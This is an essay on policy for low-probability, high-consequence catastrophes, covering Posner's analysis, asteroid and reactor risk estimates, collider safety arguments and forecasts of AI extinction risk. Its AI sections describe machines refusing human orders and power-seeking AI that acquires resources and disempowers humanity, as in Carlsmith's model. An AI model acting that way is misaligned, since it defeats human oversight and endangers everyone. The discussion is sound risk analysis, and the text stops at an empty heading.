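# Catastrophic Risk Policy: Regulating Hazards of Very Low Probability and Very Large Consequence

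## Why rare catastrophes are hard for governments

Catastrophic risk policy deals with hazards that are very unlikely in any one year but could kill millions of people or end civilisation. The usual examples are large asteroids, engineered pathogens, abrupt climate change and certain laboratory accidents. The subject draws on law, economics and the psychology of risk. A common starting point is *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), by the American judge and legal economist Richard Posner.

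Suppose a fault in a common household appliance kills 5,000 people every year, while another hazard has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 5 billion people and otherwise kills nobody. Both kill an average of 5,000 people a year. Ordinary institutions handle the appliance fairly well. Coroners record the deaths, insurers use the counts to set premiums, and bereaved families sue the manufacturer. A regulator can issue a new standard, wait three years and see whether deaths fall.

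Almost none of this works for the second hazard. It has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking in a century, so the record will almost certainly show zero deaths whether or not anyone took precautions. An official who halves the risk prevents 2,500 deaths a year on average but has no statistic to prove it. If the event does happen, there may be no courts or insurers left to settle the claims. Asteroids are a real example of such a hazard. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of Posner's book, put their expected toll at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, nearly all of it from the largest and rarest impacts.

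### Expected loss, fat tails and the word "catastrophe"

The two hazards have the same expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. Where an event can come in many sizes, the expected loss is the sum of those products over all the sizes. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, applied this to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. If such a wave comes once a century and kills 250,000 people, the average is 2,500 deaths a year, and a government should compare the yearly cost of protection with that figure. Warning sirens and public education are easily worth the money by this comparison, but moving whole populations inland usually is not.

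For some hazards, the expected loss depends heavily on the most extreme events. Human height roughly follows a normal distribution, so nobody is twice the average height, and leaving out the hundred tallest people hardly changes the mean. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme outcomes are far more likely. If events ten times as deadly are only ten times as rare, each tenfold increase in size adds as much to the expected loss as the one before it, and an analyst who leaves out the biggest events misses a good part of the total. If rarity grows more slowly than deadliness, the biggest events account for most of the expected loss. Parson suspects, however, that for climate change and bioterrorism, moderate disasters may contribute more to the expected loss than civilisation-ending ones.

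A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the loss of civilisation, and an extinction risk is one in which no humans would survive. Authors define catastrophic risk very differently, though. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, reserves the term for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. He also cites a scholar who would exclude a disaster that killed ten thousand people but include one that killed ten million, and notes that other legal writers count nuclear plant accidents and extreme weather as catastrophic risks.

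It is hard to tell what Posner counts as a catastrophe. At a 2005 seminar he spoke of events that threaten the whole world population or very large parts of it, according to *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), by the research institute Resources for the Future (RFF). The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, in *Book Reviews* (2005), read Posner's book as setting a stricter standard, which excludes the influenza of 1918 that killed 20 to 40 million people. Yet Posner listed that influenza among the catastrophic risks in *Panic & predictability* (2006), an article in The Jerusalem Post. Parson found that the outcomes Posner analyses range from a permanent 20% loss of GDP to the destruction of the Earth, and would put the line at the destruction of advanced civilisation. Stone, in another review, *Anti-Prognostication* (2005), asked why an event that killed a quarter of humanity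 should rank as "sub-catastrophic".

A reactor accident leaves behind claimants, working courts and a company with some assets, so the law can still do part of its usual job afterwards. Extinction would leave none of these, so any policy to address it has to work beforehand.

### Four causes of neglect

Societies mostly learn to manage hazards by suffering from them. When people overuse a fishery or a forest, scarcity shows up gradually in rising prices and smaller yields, and markets or governments often respond in time (Wiener 2016). A rare catastrophe may give no such signal. Wiener named this problem the "tragedy of the uncommons", after the tragedy of the commons, and traced it to several mechanisms. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, and they have no example of a rare catastrophe to recall. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the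 number of victims. Legal penalties deter too little when the harm could overwhelm any court's power to collect them. Wiener considers this inability to learn from experience a better argument for acting early than scientific uncertainty is.

Lack of experience cannot be the whole explanation, because governments also neglect hazards whose probability they have estimated. The US Army Corps of Engineers had put the chance of a flood like the one that struck New Orleans in 2005 at 0.33% a year. Posner (2008) points out in *Public policy towards catastrophe* that this is almost 10% over thirty years. People rarely notice how small risks add up. In *Thinking about the indeterminate*, the decision psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2005) gives the example of driving, where perhaps one car trip in 5 million ends in a fatal accident, yet about one American in a hundred dies in traffic.

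Protection against a global hazard is a public good. Those who pay for it receive only a fraction of the benefit and cannot exclude others from the rest. A country that deflects an asteroid, for example, saves every other country too. Posner describes in his newspaper article how small and poor countries wait for large and rich ones to act, while the rich ones hesitate because acting would reward the countries that waited.

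Expert warnings may not be enough to make governments act. In *Cassandra's Curse*, Colo (2022) models a game in which an expert who cares only about everyone's welfare tells many parties how bad a shared harm will be. The parties, who cannot check the advice, then choose how much to contribute to the harm. The intuition is that the parties know the expert has a motive to overstate the danger, because each of them restrains itself less than the common good requires. Colo shows that when the parties are numerous or the damage is mild, the expert conveys no information in equilibrium and everyone acts on prior beliefs. The model is highly stylised, but it explains how rational people can ignore honest scientists.

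Elections also discourage governments from preparing for rare disasters. A disaster that comes once a century has roughly a 4% chance of falling within a given four-year term, so a politician who skips the precautions will probably leave office without facing one. A politician who funds them bears the cost now and has no visible result to show if they work. Using data on disasters, government spending and election returns, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that voters reward the incumbent president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness, although they estimated that a dollar of preparedness averts about $15 of later damage.

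A 2022 article by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, seems to conflict with that finding. It suggests that legislators wrongly assume voters prefer help after a disaster, when voters care about preparation just as much. If so, better information could correct part of the neglect. Both results can be true, since a voter may want preparation but be unable to tell at the ballot box who provided it. Both also concern familiar kinds of natural disaster, so they are weak evidence about support for protection against something that has never happened.

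The last cause is how people handle small probabilities, though the evidence is more mixed than Posner suggested. He argued that people dismiss low probabilities. At the 2005 seminar he spoke of an "imagination cost", because some hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously". In his book, according to Stone's summary, he blamed scientific illiteracy and a history of failed prophecies, such as the astronomer Carl Sagan's 1991 warning that oil fires in the Gulf War could cause a year without a summer. But Wiener and Parson both point to research finding that people ignore many small risks and overestimate those that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded. Fischhoff, who works in this field, complained that Posner's conclusions often did not match his reading of the literature, and that Posner gave equal weight to sources of very different quality.

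So the public can worry too much or too little about a hazard, depending on qualities other than its probability. Wiener expects people to neglect the rarest global hazards rather than overreact to them. In a talk on *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he argued that experts worry about these hazards more than the public does, the opposite of the pattern for vivid and familiar dangers.

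Government agencies also sometimes treat small risks as zero. Phillips-Robins notes that the US Supreme Court has in some circumstances allowed them to do this with small and uncertain risks of disaster. In 2022, he could find no public regulatory cost-benefit assessment that valued pandemic mitigation, the prevention of bioterrorism or the control of hostile AI. Some cut-off is defensible, because officials have limited attention and, as Wiener says, the number of conceivable catastrophes grows without end as one considers lower probabilities. But a cut-off based on probability alone ignores the size of the loss, which is the only reason to consider these hazards.

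### Posner's book

Posner was a founder of law and economics, a school that had often warned against regulation. Wiener thought this made Posner's book more persuasive, because Posner was using cost-benefit analysis, which is associated with striking regulations down, to argue for more government action.

Posner sorts catastrophic risks into four classes: natural events, scientific accidents, unintended by-products of economic activity, and deliberate attacks. He then dismisses most candidates. Earthquakes, volcanoes, natural pandemics and the loss of biodiversity are too small by his standard, and self-replicating nanomachines too remote. One case remains in each class:

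- an asteroid impact;
- a "strangelet" accident, in which a particle collider creates a hypothetical form of matter that converts the whole Earth into more of itself;
- abrupt climate change, as distinct from the gradual warming to which he thought people could adapt;
- a bioterrorist attack with a pathogen engineered to defeat existing defences.

Parson summarizes the argument in four claims. These risks are likely enough to deserve serious study, and some are growing. They get less attention than their severity warrants, partly because psychological, cultural and social factors make it hard to think clearly about them. A simple framework based on cost-benefit analysis can handle them, even when the inputs are wide bounds or slightly informed speculation. That framework indicates that governments should do substantially more.

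Parson agrees with Posner that the dangers are real, that governments neglect them and that more effort is justified, but rejects his claim about the framework. He thinks Posner reaches those conclusions through separate arguments for each hazard, and that the common method is "so rough as to be nearly useless". Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, makes a related point about economics generally in a text published by the Australian Treasury (2026). He argues that the discipline's standard tools suit marginal changes and risks that can be priced, and that economists are less comfortable with enormous events whose probabilities are themselves uncertain.

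Fischhoff asked how Posner could know that society is doing too little about these risks if nobody knows how large they are. For asteroids, the question can be answered, because astronomers can count the objects and estimate how often they strike. NASA at the time spent about $4 million a year, out of a budget of more than $10 billion, on mapping the dangerous ones. For the other three risks, Fischhoff's question is a serious objection, and the argument for doing more rests on judgements about probability that Posner's critics could dispute.

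### Superintelligent machines in 2004

Posner classed artificial intelligence among scientific accidents. *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, collects the relevant passages. He expected robots of human and then greater intelligence perhaps "decades, not centuries" away, and thought that people might end up as "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees", of little use or interest to their successors. Such a machine need not be conscious or have emotions to be destructive. He worried about a kind of revolt, in which machines become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species. MIRI contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who think a powerful system could be dangerous without revolting, because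 almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire resources, including those on which human life depends.

Posner discussed the risk from AI but did not analyze it in the detail that he gave to asteroids and colliders. By Parson's account, he judged that AI would become a real threat only after decades of scientific advance. Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, was disappointed by the lack of analysis and guessed that the reason was Posner's expertise, which was in law and economics, while AI risk looked more like an engineering problem.

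Posner's 2004 forecast for AI, "decades, not centuries", still looks reasonable, but his decision to set the matter aside looks weaker. Legal writers no longer treat AI as a topic for later. Phillips-Robins opens with a policymaker who must decide what to do about it, and Kolt (2024) describes "algorithmic black swans", high-impact harms from unsafe AI that are hard to foresee because larger models and datasets can produce new abilities without warning. Leigh's 2026 text names advanced AI and synthetic biology among the technologies that may add to the risk of extinction. If Kolt is right that new abilities can appear suddenly, a distant expected date was a weak reason for delay even in 2004. Posner himself made a better argument in the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, where he wrote that the danger would be greater in several decades, which left time to prepare, but that "we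 must begin."

### The instruments

Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue in *Addressing catastrophic risks* that policy should reduce the risks of catastrophe to an efficient level. Eliminating catastrophes is impossible, they argue, and often undesirable even where a ban on a dangerous activity would work. Governments have seven main instruments for reducing these risks.

- Liability: courts make those who cause harm pay for it, which gives them a reason to take care beforehand.
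- Insurance: an insurer takes on the loss for a premium, and can charge careless clients more.
- Standards and licences: a regulator prescribes precautions, or forbids an activity to anyone without permission.
- Taxes: the state puts a price on the risk, or on something that drives it, such as greenhouse-gas emissions.
- Research review: an outside body examines dangerous experiments before scientists run them.
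- Public programmes: governments buy protection directly, for example telescopes that track asteroids.
- Treaties: states commit one another to precautions that each would otherwise leave to the rest.

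## Estimating the probability of an event with no record

An insurer setting a premium, a regulator writing a standard and a government buying telescopes to look for asteroids all need some idea of how likely the catastrophe is. They can estimate this fairly well for asteroid impacts. For a reactor meltdown in the 1970s, or a collider accident, analysts had to estimate the probability from theory and indirect evidence. For advanced AI, they rely mostly on expert opinion.

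### Asteroid impact rates

Besides counting the asteroids that pass near the Earth, astronomers study the marks that past impacts left on the Earth and the Moon. Parson gives these rates, which date from the mid-2000s:

| Diameter | Average interval | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 m | A few centuries | Destroys a 50 km circle of forest, as in Siberia in 1908 |
| About 100 m | A few thousand years | Destroys the area of a large city |
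| 1–2 km | 100,000 to 1 million years | On land, destroys an area the size of France; at sea, causes tsunamis across a hemisphere or more |
| 10 km | 50 to 100 million years | Kills most or all people |

The last row works out to a probability of 1 or 2 in 100 million per year. Nobody has witnessed such an impact, but smaller ones happen often enough to test the method behind the estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) recommend in *Probing the Improbable* this kind of check for any rare hazard that has smaller, more common versions. The numbers are still not exact, and Ord and his colleagues quote about 1 in a billion per year for large impacts, a tenth of Parson's rate or less.

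Research can also replace the average with calculations for individual objects. By May 2006 astronomers had catalogued 159 of an estimated 200 to 250 asteroids that were at least a kilometre wide and could pass within 7.5 million km of the Earth. Once they know an object's orbit, they can calculate whether it is on course to hit. They then need the background rate only for the objects they haven't found.

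### Fault trees and nuclear reactors

A machine that has never had a serious accident may still have parts that fail regularly. Probabilistic risk assessment uses the failure rates of the parts, and the sequences that link them, to calculate how often the whole system will fail. The engineer starts from the accident, such as a melted reactor core, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, drawing a diagram called a fault tree. Where several failures must coincide, the engineer multiplies their probabilities, and where any one would be enough, adds them.

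Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in 100 years on average. Two emergency pumps stand by, either of which could cool the core alone, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. The core melts only if the cooling goes and both pumps fail:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million per year.

This multiplication assumes that the pumps fail independently, but the same crew may have serviced both badly, or one flood may reach both. If 5% of pump failures have a shared cause that disables every pump, both pumps fail about 6 times in 10,000 instead of once, and the chance of a melted core rises to about 6 in a million. A third pump would cut the risk a hundredfold if failures were independent, but with the shared cause it cuts the risk by only about 15%.

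Engineers call these common-cause failures. A procedures report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines them as dependent failures whose causes the tree does not explicitly include, and describes how to add them. To see how much they contribute, the commission's staff set the common-cause terms to zero in risk assessments of five plants, as described in a commission document on reducing such failures.

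Missing sequences are harder to deal with. Suppose operators misread their instruments and switch off working pumps in 1 of every 1,000 losses of cooling. That adds 10 in a million per year, more than everything else in the example combined. If nobody thought of this sequence, the arithmetic would not reveal the omission.

The method was tested publicly on nuclear reactors. In 1957, when the US Congress was considering a law on nuclear liability, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on the chance of a major accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, they estimated around 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), though the agency admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Officials wanted a firmer estimate, and sixty people worked for three years on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor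 Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They calculated that accidents at 100 reactors would give the average American a 1 in 5 billion chance of being killed each year, and that other accidents and disasters were about 10,000 times as likely to kill large numbers of people. They estimated that their probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

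At the time, commercial reactors of these types had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. That was weak evidence of safety, since reactors could easily run that long without a meltdown even if 1 in 100 melted down every year. The estimate therefore depended almost entirely on the fault trees.

Critics attacked Rasmussen's study, and in 1977 the commission set up a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, in their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, praised the method but called some calculations "indefensible" and objected to the soothing tone of the executive summary, which the commission disowned. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, on the American television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his panel had no reason to think Rasmussen's group had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure the group had greatly understated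 the uncertainty.

Two months later, in 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Thomas Wellock, the commission's historian, points out in *The Reactor Safety Study* that Rasmussen's group had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important routes to a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. He thinks the method became more useful once its users looked for weaknesses in reactors instead of trying to prove them safe.

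The 1975 study's numerical estimates were less successful. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The nuclear industry's research institute defended the results, and its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that they understated the risk by less than a factor of four, if at all, and probably overstated it. Power reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the 1975 rate would predict about one melted core. There have been at least five, with one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 (a design the study did not cover) and three at Fukushima in 2011. If Fukushima counts as one accident, there have been three accidents where the study's rate predicts one, and three or more would happen by chance about one time in twelve. So the central estimate may have been too low, but it was not absurd. Fukushima also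 shows why analysts should not treat neighbouring reactors as independent, since a single tsunami knocked out the backup power of several.

### Survival as evidence: the strangelet scenario

Some hazards have no parts to test. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at very high energies. Some people feared that a collision might set off the strangelet accident on Posner's list. Strangelets, if they exist, contain many "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it, then capture electrons, become negative again and attract another nucleus. If nothing stopped this process, the Earth would become a dense ball about 100 metres in radius.

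Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the danger. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found that a disaster could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) lasted long enough to do harm, their preferred charge were negative, and a collision could make them. They thought each condition unlikely, especially the last, because strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot. In one model, the chance of making a typical dangerous strangelet during the collider's whole life was about 2 in 10<sup>35</sup>.

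The reviewers also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. If the Moon has survived N comparable collisions, the chance of disaster in each one is probably no more than about 1 in N. RHIC would produce about 200 billion collisions in ten years, so the chance of disaster over that period is at most about 200 billion divided by N. But it is hard to decide which natural collisions are comparable to RHIC's.

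| Natural collisions that count as comparable | Effective number on the Moon | Upper bound for RHIC's ten-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of older accelerators | 10<sup>22</sup> | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold on iron, at the energy of older accelerators | 10<sup>17</sup> | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | None |

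Parson reports the Brookhaven bounds as 1 in 500,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500 billion per year, but the published review gives the figures in the table, which cover the full ten years. Jaffe and colleagues took the first row very seriously because they expected strangelets to form more readily at lower energies. Requiring a closer match to RHIC's conditions gives a much weaker bound, or none.

Another problem with the Moon comparison was that a cosmic ray strikes a stationary nucleus there, so whatever the collision produces moves at high speed and would probably break up before it stopped. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, and a strangelet might be left almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in the CERN paper *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would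 drift in the gas between the stars and end up inside new stars, which they would destroy in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. The physicists used this rate to derive an upper bound of about 1 in 500 million per year on the risk from RHIC.

This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to do damage on Earth but decay before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that observation alone provided no wholly satisfactory limit under worst-case assumptions, and they relied on theory.

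The physicist Adrian Kent argued in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that the bounds were much less reassuring than originally suggested. The true risk could be anywhere below an upper bound, including zero. But if the bound is the only reassurance available, Kent argued, people should ask whether they would accept a risk of that size. With 6 billion people alive, the CERN bound allows an expected loss of up to 120 deaths over ten years, and Brookhaven's weakest bound allows up to 60,000. Kent thought no government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

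Kent also found plain mistakes. The CERN paper concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, although its bound was consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. After Kent objected, the reviewers removed the remark and declined to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent used British limits on radiation risks to argue for a bound far below 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> per year. Posner uses a cost-benefit calculation for the collider to examine whether the physics was worth even a tiny risk.

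### Why survival can mislead

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) describe a more general weakness of arguments from survival, known as an observation selection effect. If something destroyed most inhabited planets every 10,000 years, the only people able to study the question would live on the lucky planets that remained. They would find an unbroken record of survival and might wrongly conclude that they were safe.

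One remedy is to look at objects whose destruction would not have killed the observers. The other planets of the solar system have not turned into strange matter or black holes in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers would have noticed if they had. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, another feared accident, in which a collision would push a region of empty space into a lower energy state and the region would expand at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Light from the region would arrive no sooner than the region itself, so nobody could observe that it had destroyed somewhere else.

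For this case Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. From estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. They combined this with the Brookhaven review's claim that natural collisions would trigger disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, and put the risk from accelerators below 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> per year.

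In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent responded to an early version of the paper by arguing that this inference fails for most catastrophes. A strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists. If such events strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it formed, so a late formation date is no evidence about that rate. The objection applies less to vacuum decay, which would also destroy regions where planets had yet to form, and the revised paper relies on the formation date for vacuum decay in particular. Kent's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that on sufficiently cautious assumptions the Brookhaven figures support a factor of only 10, not 1,000.

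### The chance that the argument is wrong

RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom fixed this flaw in its safety case. Ord and colleagues used the episode to argue that any estimate of a very small probability depends on an argument that might be unsound. If a report puts a risk at 1 in a billion, that figure is the probability of disaster given that the report's argument is sound.

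Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so X can happen in two ways: with a sound argument or with a flawed one. The probability of each is the chance of that state of affairs multiplied by the chance of catastrophe within it. Adding the two gives

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose the report states a risk of 1 in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the risk if there is a flaw is 1 in 10,000. The first term is then just under 1 in a billion and the second is 1 in 10 million. The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

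The correction matters only when the stated probability is tiny. A flaw that adds 1 in 10 million makes no practical difference to a risk of 10%. If the stated probability of disaster were close to 1, the same reasoning would lower it, so the correction is not a general argument for pessimism.

How often are scientific arguments flawed? One study cited by Ord and colleagues estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were examined as closely as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of error is probably higher, although physics may do better than medicine. They divide possible errors into three kinds:

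- The theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody then knew about heat from radioactivity.
- The model may leave something out. A 1954 American bomb test, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had neglected the part played by one form of lithium.
- The calculation may be wrong. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

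The CERN paper on strangelets takes about 30 steps to reach its conclusion. Even if each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere is about 0.3%, more than a million times the paper's upper bound on the yearly risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a CERN physicist, speaking at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at CERN's later machine, the Large Hadron Collider, below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. It points out that the chance that such a number is wrong is far greater than the number itself.

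The crucial term is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails, for which there is usually no evidence. Ord and colleagues consider a limit of 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider and suppose that the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, which they think is a bold assumption without further argument. A physicist can answer that a flawed proof of safety is not evidence of danger. Jaffe and colleagues made this point about the cosmic-ray bounds, noting that the assumptions that would defeat the bounds would not make strangelets any easier to produce. This is a good reason to put P(X|not A) well below 0.15%, but not at zero, because the theory behind the reply could also be wrong.

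The best remedy is to add independent arguments. The physicists who assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider first argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. They then argued that black holes that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, and that cosmic rays would already have shown these to be harmless. Finally, they argued that stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still see. The safety case fails only if all three arguments do. Ord and colleagues also suggest having one team try to assess the danger objectively while a second tries to prove it.

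### Expert judgement and AI

When there is neither a record nor an agreed theory, the remaining option is to ask experts, whose estimates can be poor. According to Kent, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere or the oceans had been more than 3 in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The surviving technical report contains no such calculation. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

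Modern surveys are more careful. In 2022 the US-based Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks, and it published the results in 2023 as *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions about politics and economics. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them over several months. The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so on the long-range questions they partly rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

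The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Superforecasters' good record on short-term questions may not make them much better at long-range forecasts, and people who already fear AI may be more likely to become experts on its risks, so neither group's forecasts are obviously more reliable. Both groups underestimated how soon AI systems would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in 2025, years before either group's median forecast.

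The wording of a question also affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%. When the question specified that the cause would be human inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the result suggests that many respondents don't have a settled probability in mind.

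Some researchers have tried to break the problem into steps, much as an engineer does with a reactor. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), multiplied six probabilities for the period to 2070:

- people can build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level (65%);
- they have strong incentives to do so (80%);
- systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do (40%);
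- some systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%);
- this grows until humanity as a whole has lost power (40%);
- the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Listing the steps helps people find where they disagree, but moderate disagreements about each step can multiply into an enormous one about the result. Halving all six probabilities gives 0.08%, while setting each at 90% gives 53%. An engineer can settle a dispute about a pump's failure rate by testing it a thousand times, but most of Carlsmith's steps have no comparable test. His list also has the weaknesses of a fault tree, because the steps may share causes and it leaves out other routes to disaster, such as deliberate misuse.

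*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such rough numbers by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned of disaster before its fatal launch in 1986. Decision-makers often have to work with contested judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The paper also rejects the objection that a tiny probability of a huge loss could justify banning almost anything, arguing that the claimed probabilities for AI are very far from tiny.

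The survey results are consistent with it on that point. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 per year, and the experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600. Even the lower figure is thousands of times the rate of 10 km asteroid impacts, though unlike the collider bounds, it could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. A policymaker who accepts anything near these estimates is dealing with a risk closer in probability to a reactor meltdown than to a strangelet disaster, and the loss would be much larger than that from a meltdown.

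## Posner's cost-benefit analysis of extinction risks

Once a government has even a rough estimate of a catastrophe's probability, it can ask how much protection is worth buying. In his book, Posner tries to answer this with a four-step cost-benefit analysis.

The first step is to put a monetary value on the lives at stake. Economists infer this value from what people pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is the value of a statistical life (VSL). Posner's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) gives $7 million as the median estimate for American workers in their prime. The figure is lower in poorer countries, where people have less to spend on safety.

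The second step is to multiply the total loss by its probability, which gives the expected loss. The third is to discount future costs and benefits, because people value money now more than money later. At 3% a year, $100 in ten years counts as about $74 today. The last step is to compare the cost of a precaution with how much it would reduce the expected loss.

Extinction makes most of these steps harder. VSL studies mostly concern risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, far above the yearly risk from a large asteroid. The probability of extinction may be unknown, and discounting gives almost no weight to the distant future that extinction would destroy. Posner therefore adjusted the standard method in four ways.

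### Posner's four adjustments

At a discount rate of 4% a year, $1 million of damage a century from now counts as only about $20,000. Posner suggests treating the rate as a choice about how far ahead to care. A loss of $1 every year forever has a present value of $1 divided by the discount rate, which is $25 at 4% and $100 at 1%. Without discounting, the same loss adds up to $25 in 25 years and $100 in a century. Using a 4% rate is therefore like giving full weight to the next generation and none to later ones, while using 1% is like giving full weight to everyone living this century. Posner leans towards the lower rate and says that 1% could be the upper limit, since most people care somewhat whether civilisation survives beyond the century. The equivalence holds only for losses that are the same every year. If a single disaster is fifty years away, discounting at 4% leaves 14% of the loss,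 but a 25-year horizon excludes it entirely.

Posner also suggests adding up a risk over a century instead of quoting it per year. A 1 in 75 million annual chance of a 10 km asteroid hitting Earth then becomes about 1 in 750,000, which he thinks may justify spending several hundred million dollars, or perhaps several billion. Parson complains that Posner sketches alternatives to discounting and then doesn't use them. Posner's calculations for the collider and the climate simply apply a 3% discount rate.

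Posner's second adjustment is what he calls a "modest version of the precautionary principle". Happiness rises only weakly with wealth, and people in rich countries spend more and more of their money on keeping ahead of one another. They also dislike gambling with a long and healthy life. Posner concludes that further growth in consumption is unlikely to be worth any increase in catastrophic risk it brings. Parson thinks this may well be correct, but points out that Posner neither quantifies the adjustment nor says when he is applying it.

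For hazards of unknown probability, Posner turns the calculation round. If a government spends C each year to prevent a loss L, its spending equals the expected loss when the annual probability is

P = C/L.

Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis divides what the government spends to prevent a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause, which gives the probability implied by the spending. Spending $1 billion to prevent a loss of $100 billion, for example, implies a probability of 1 in 100. If independent estimates are much higher, the government may be spending too little.

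In his last adjustment, Posner divides the value of a statistical life (VSL) by 100 when the probability of death is below one in a million, so a life ordinarily valued at $5 million is valued at $50,000.

### The price of each catastrophe

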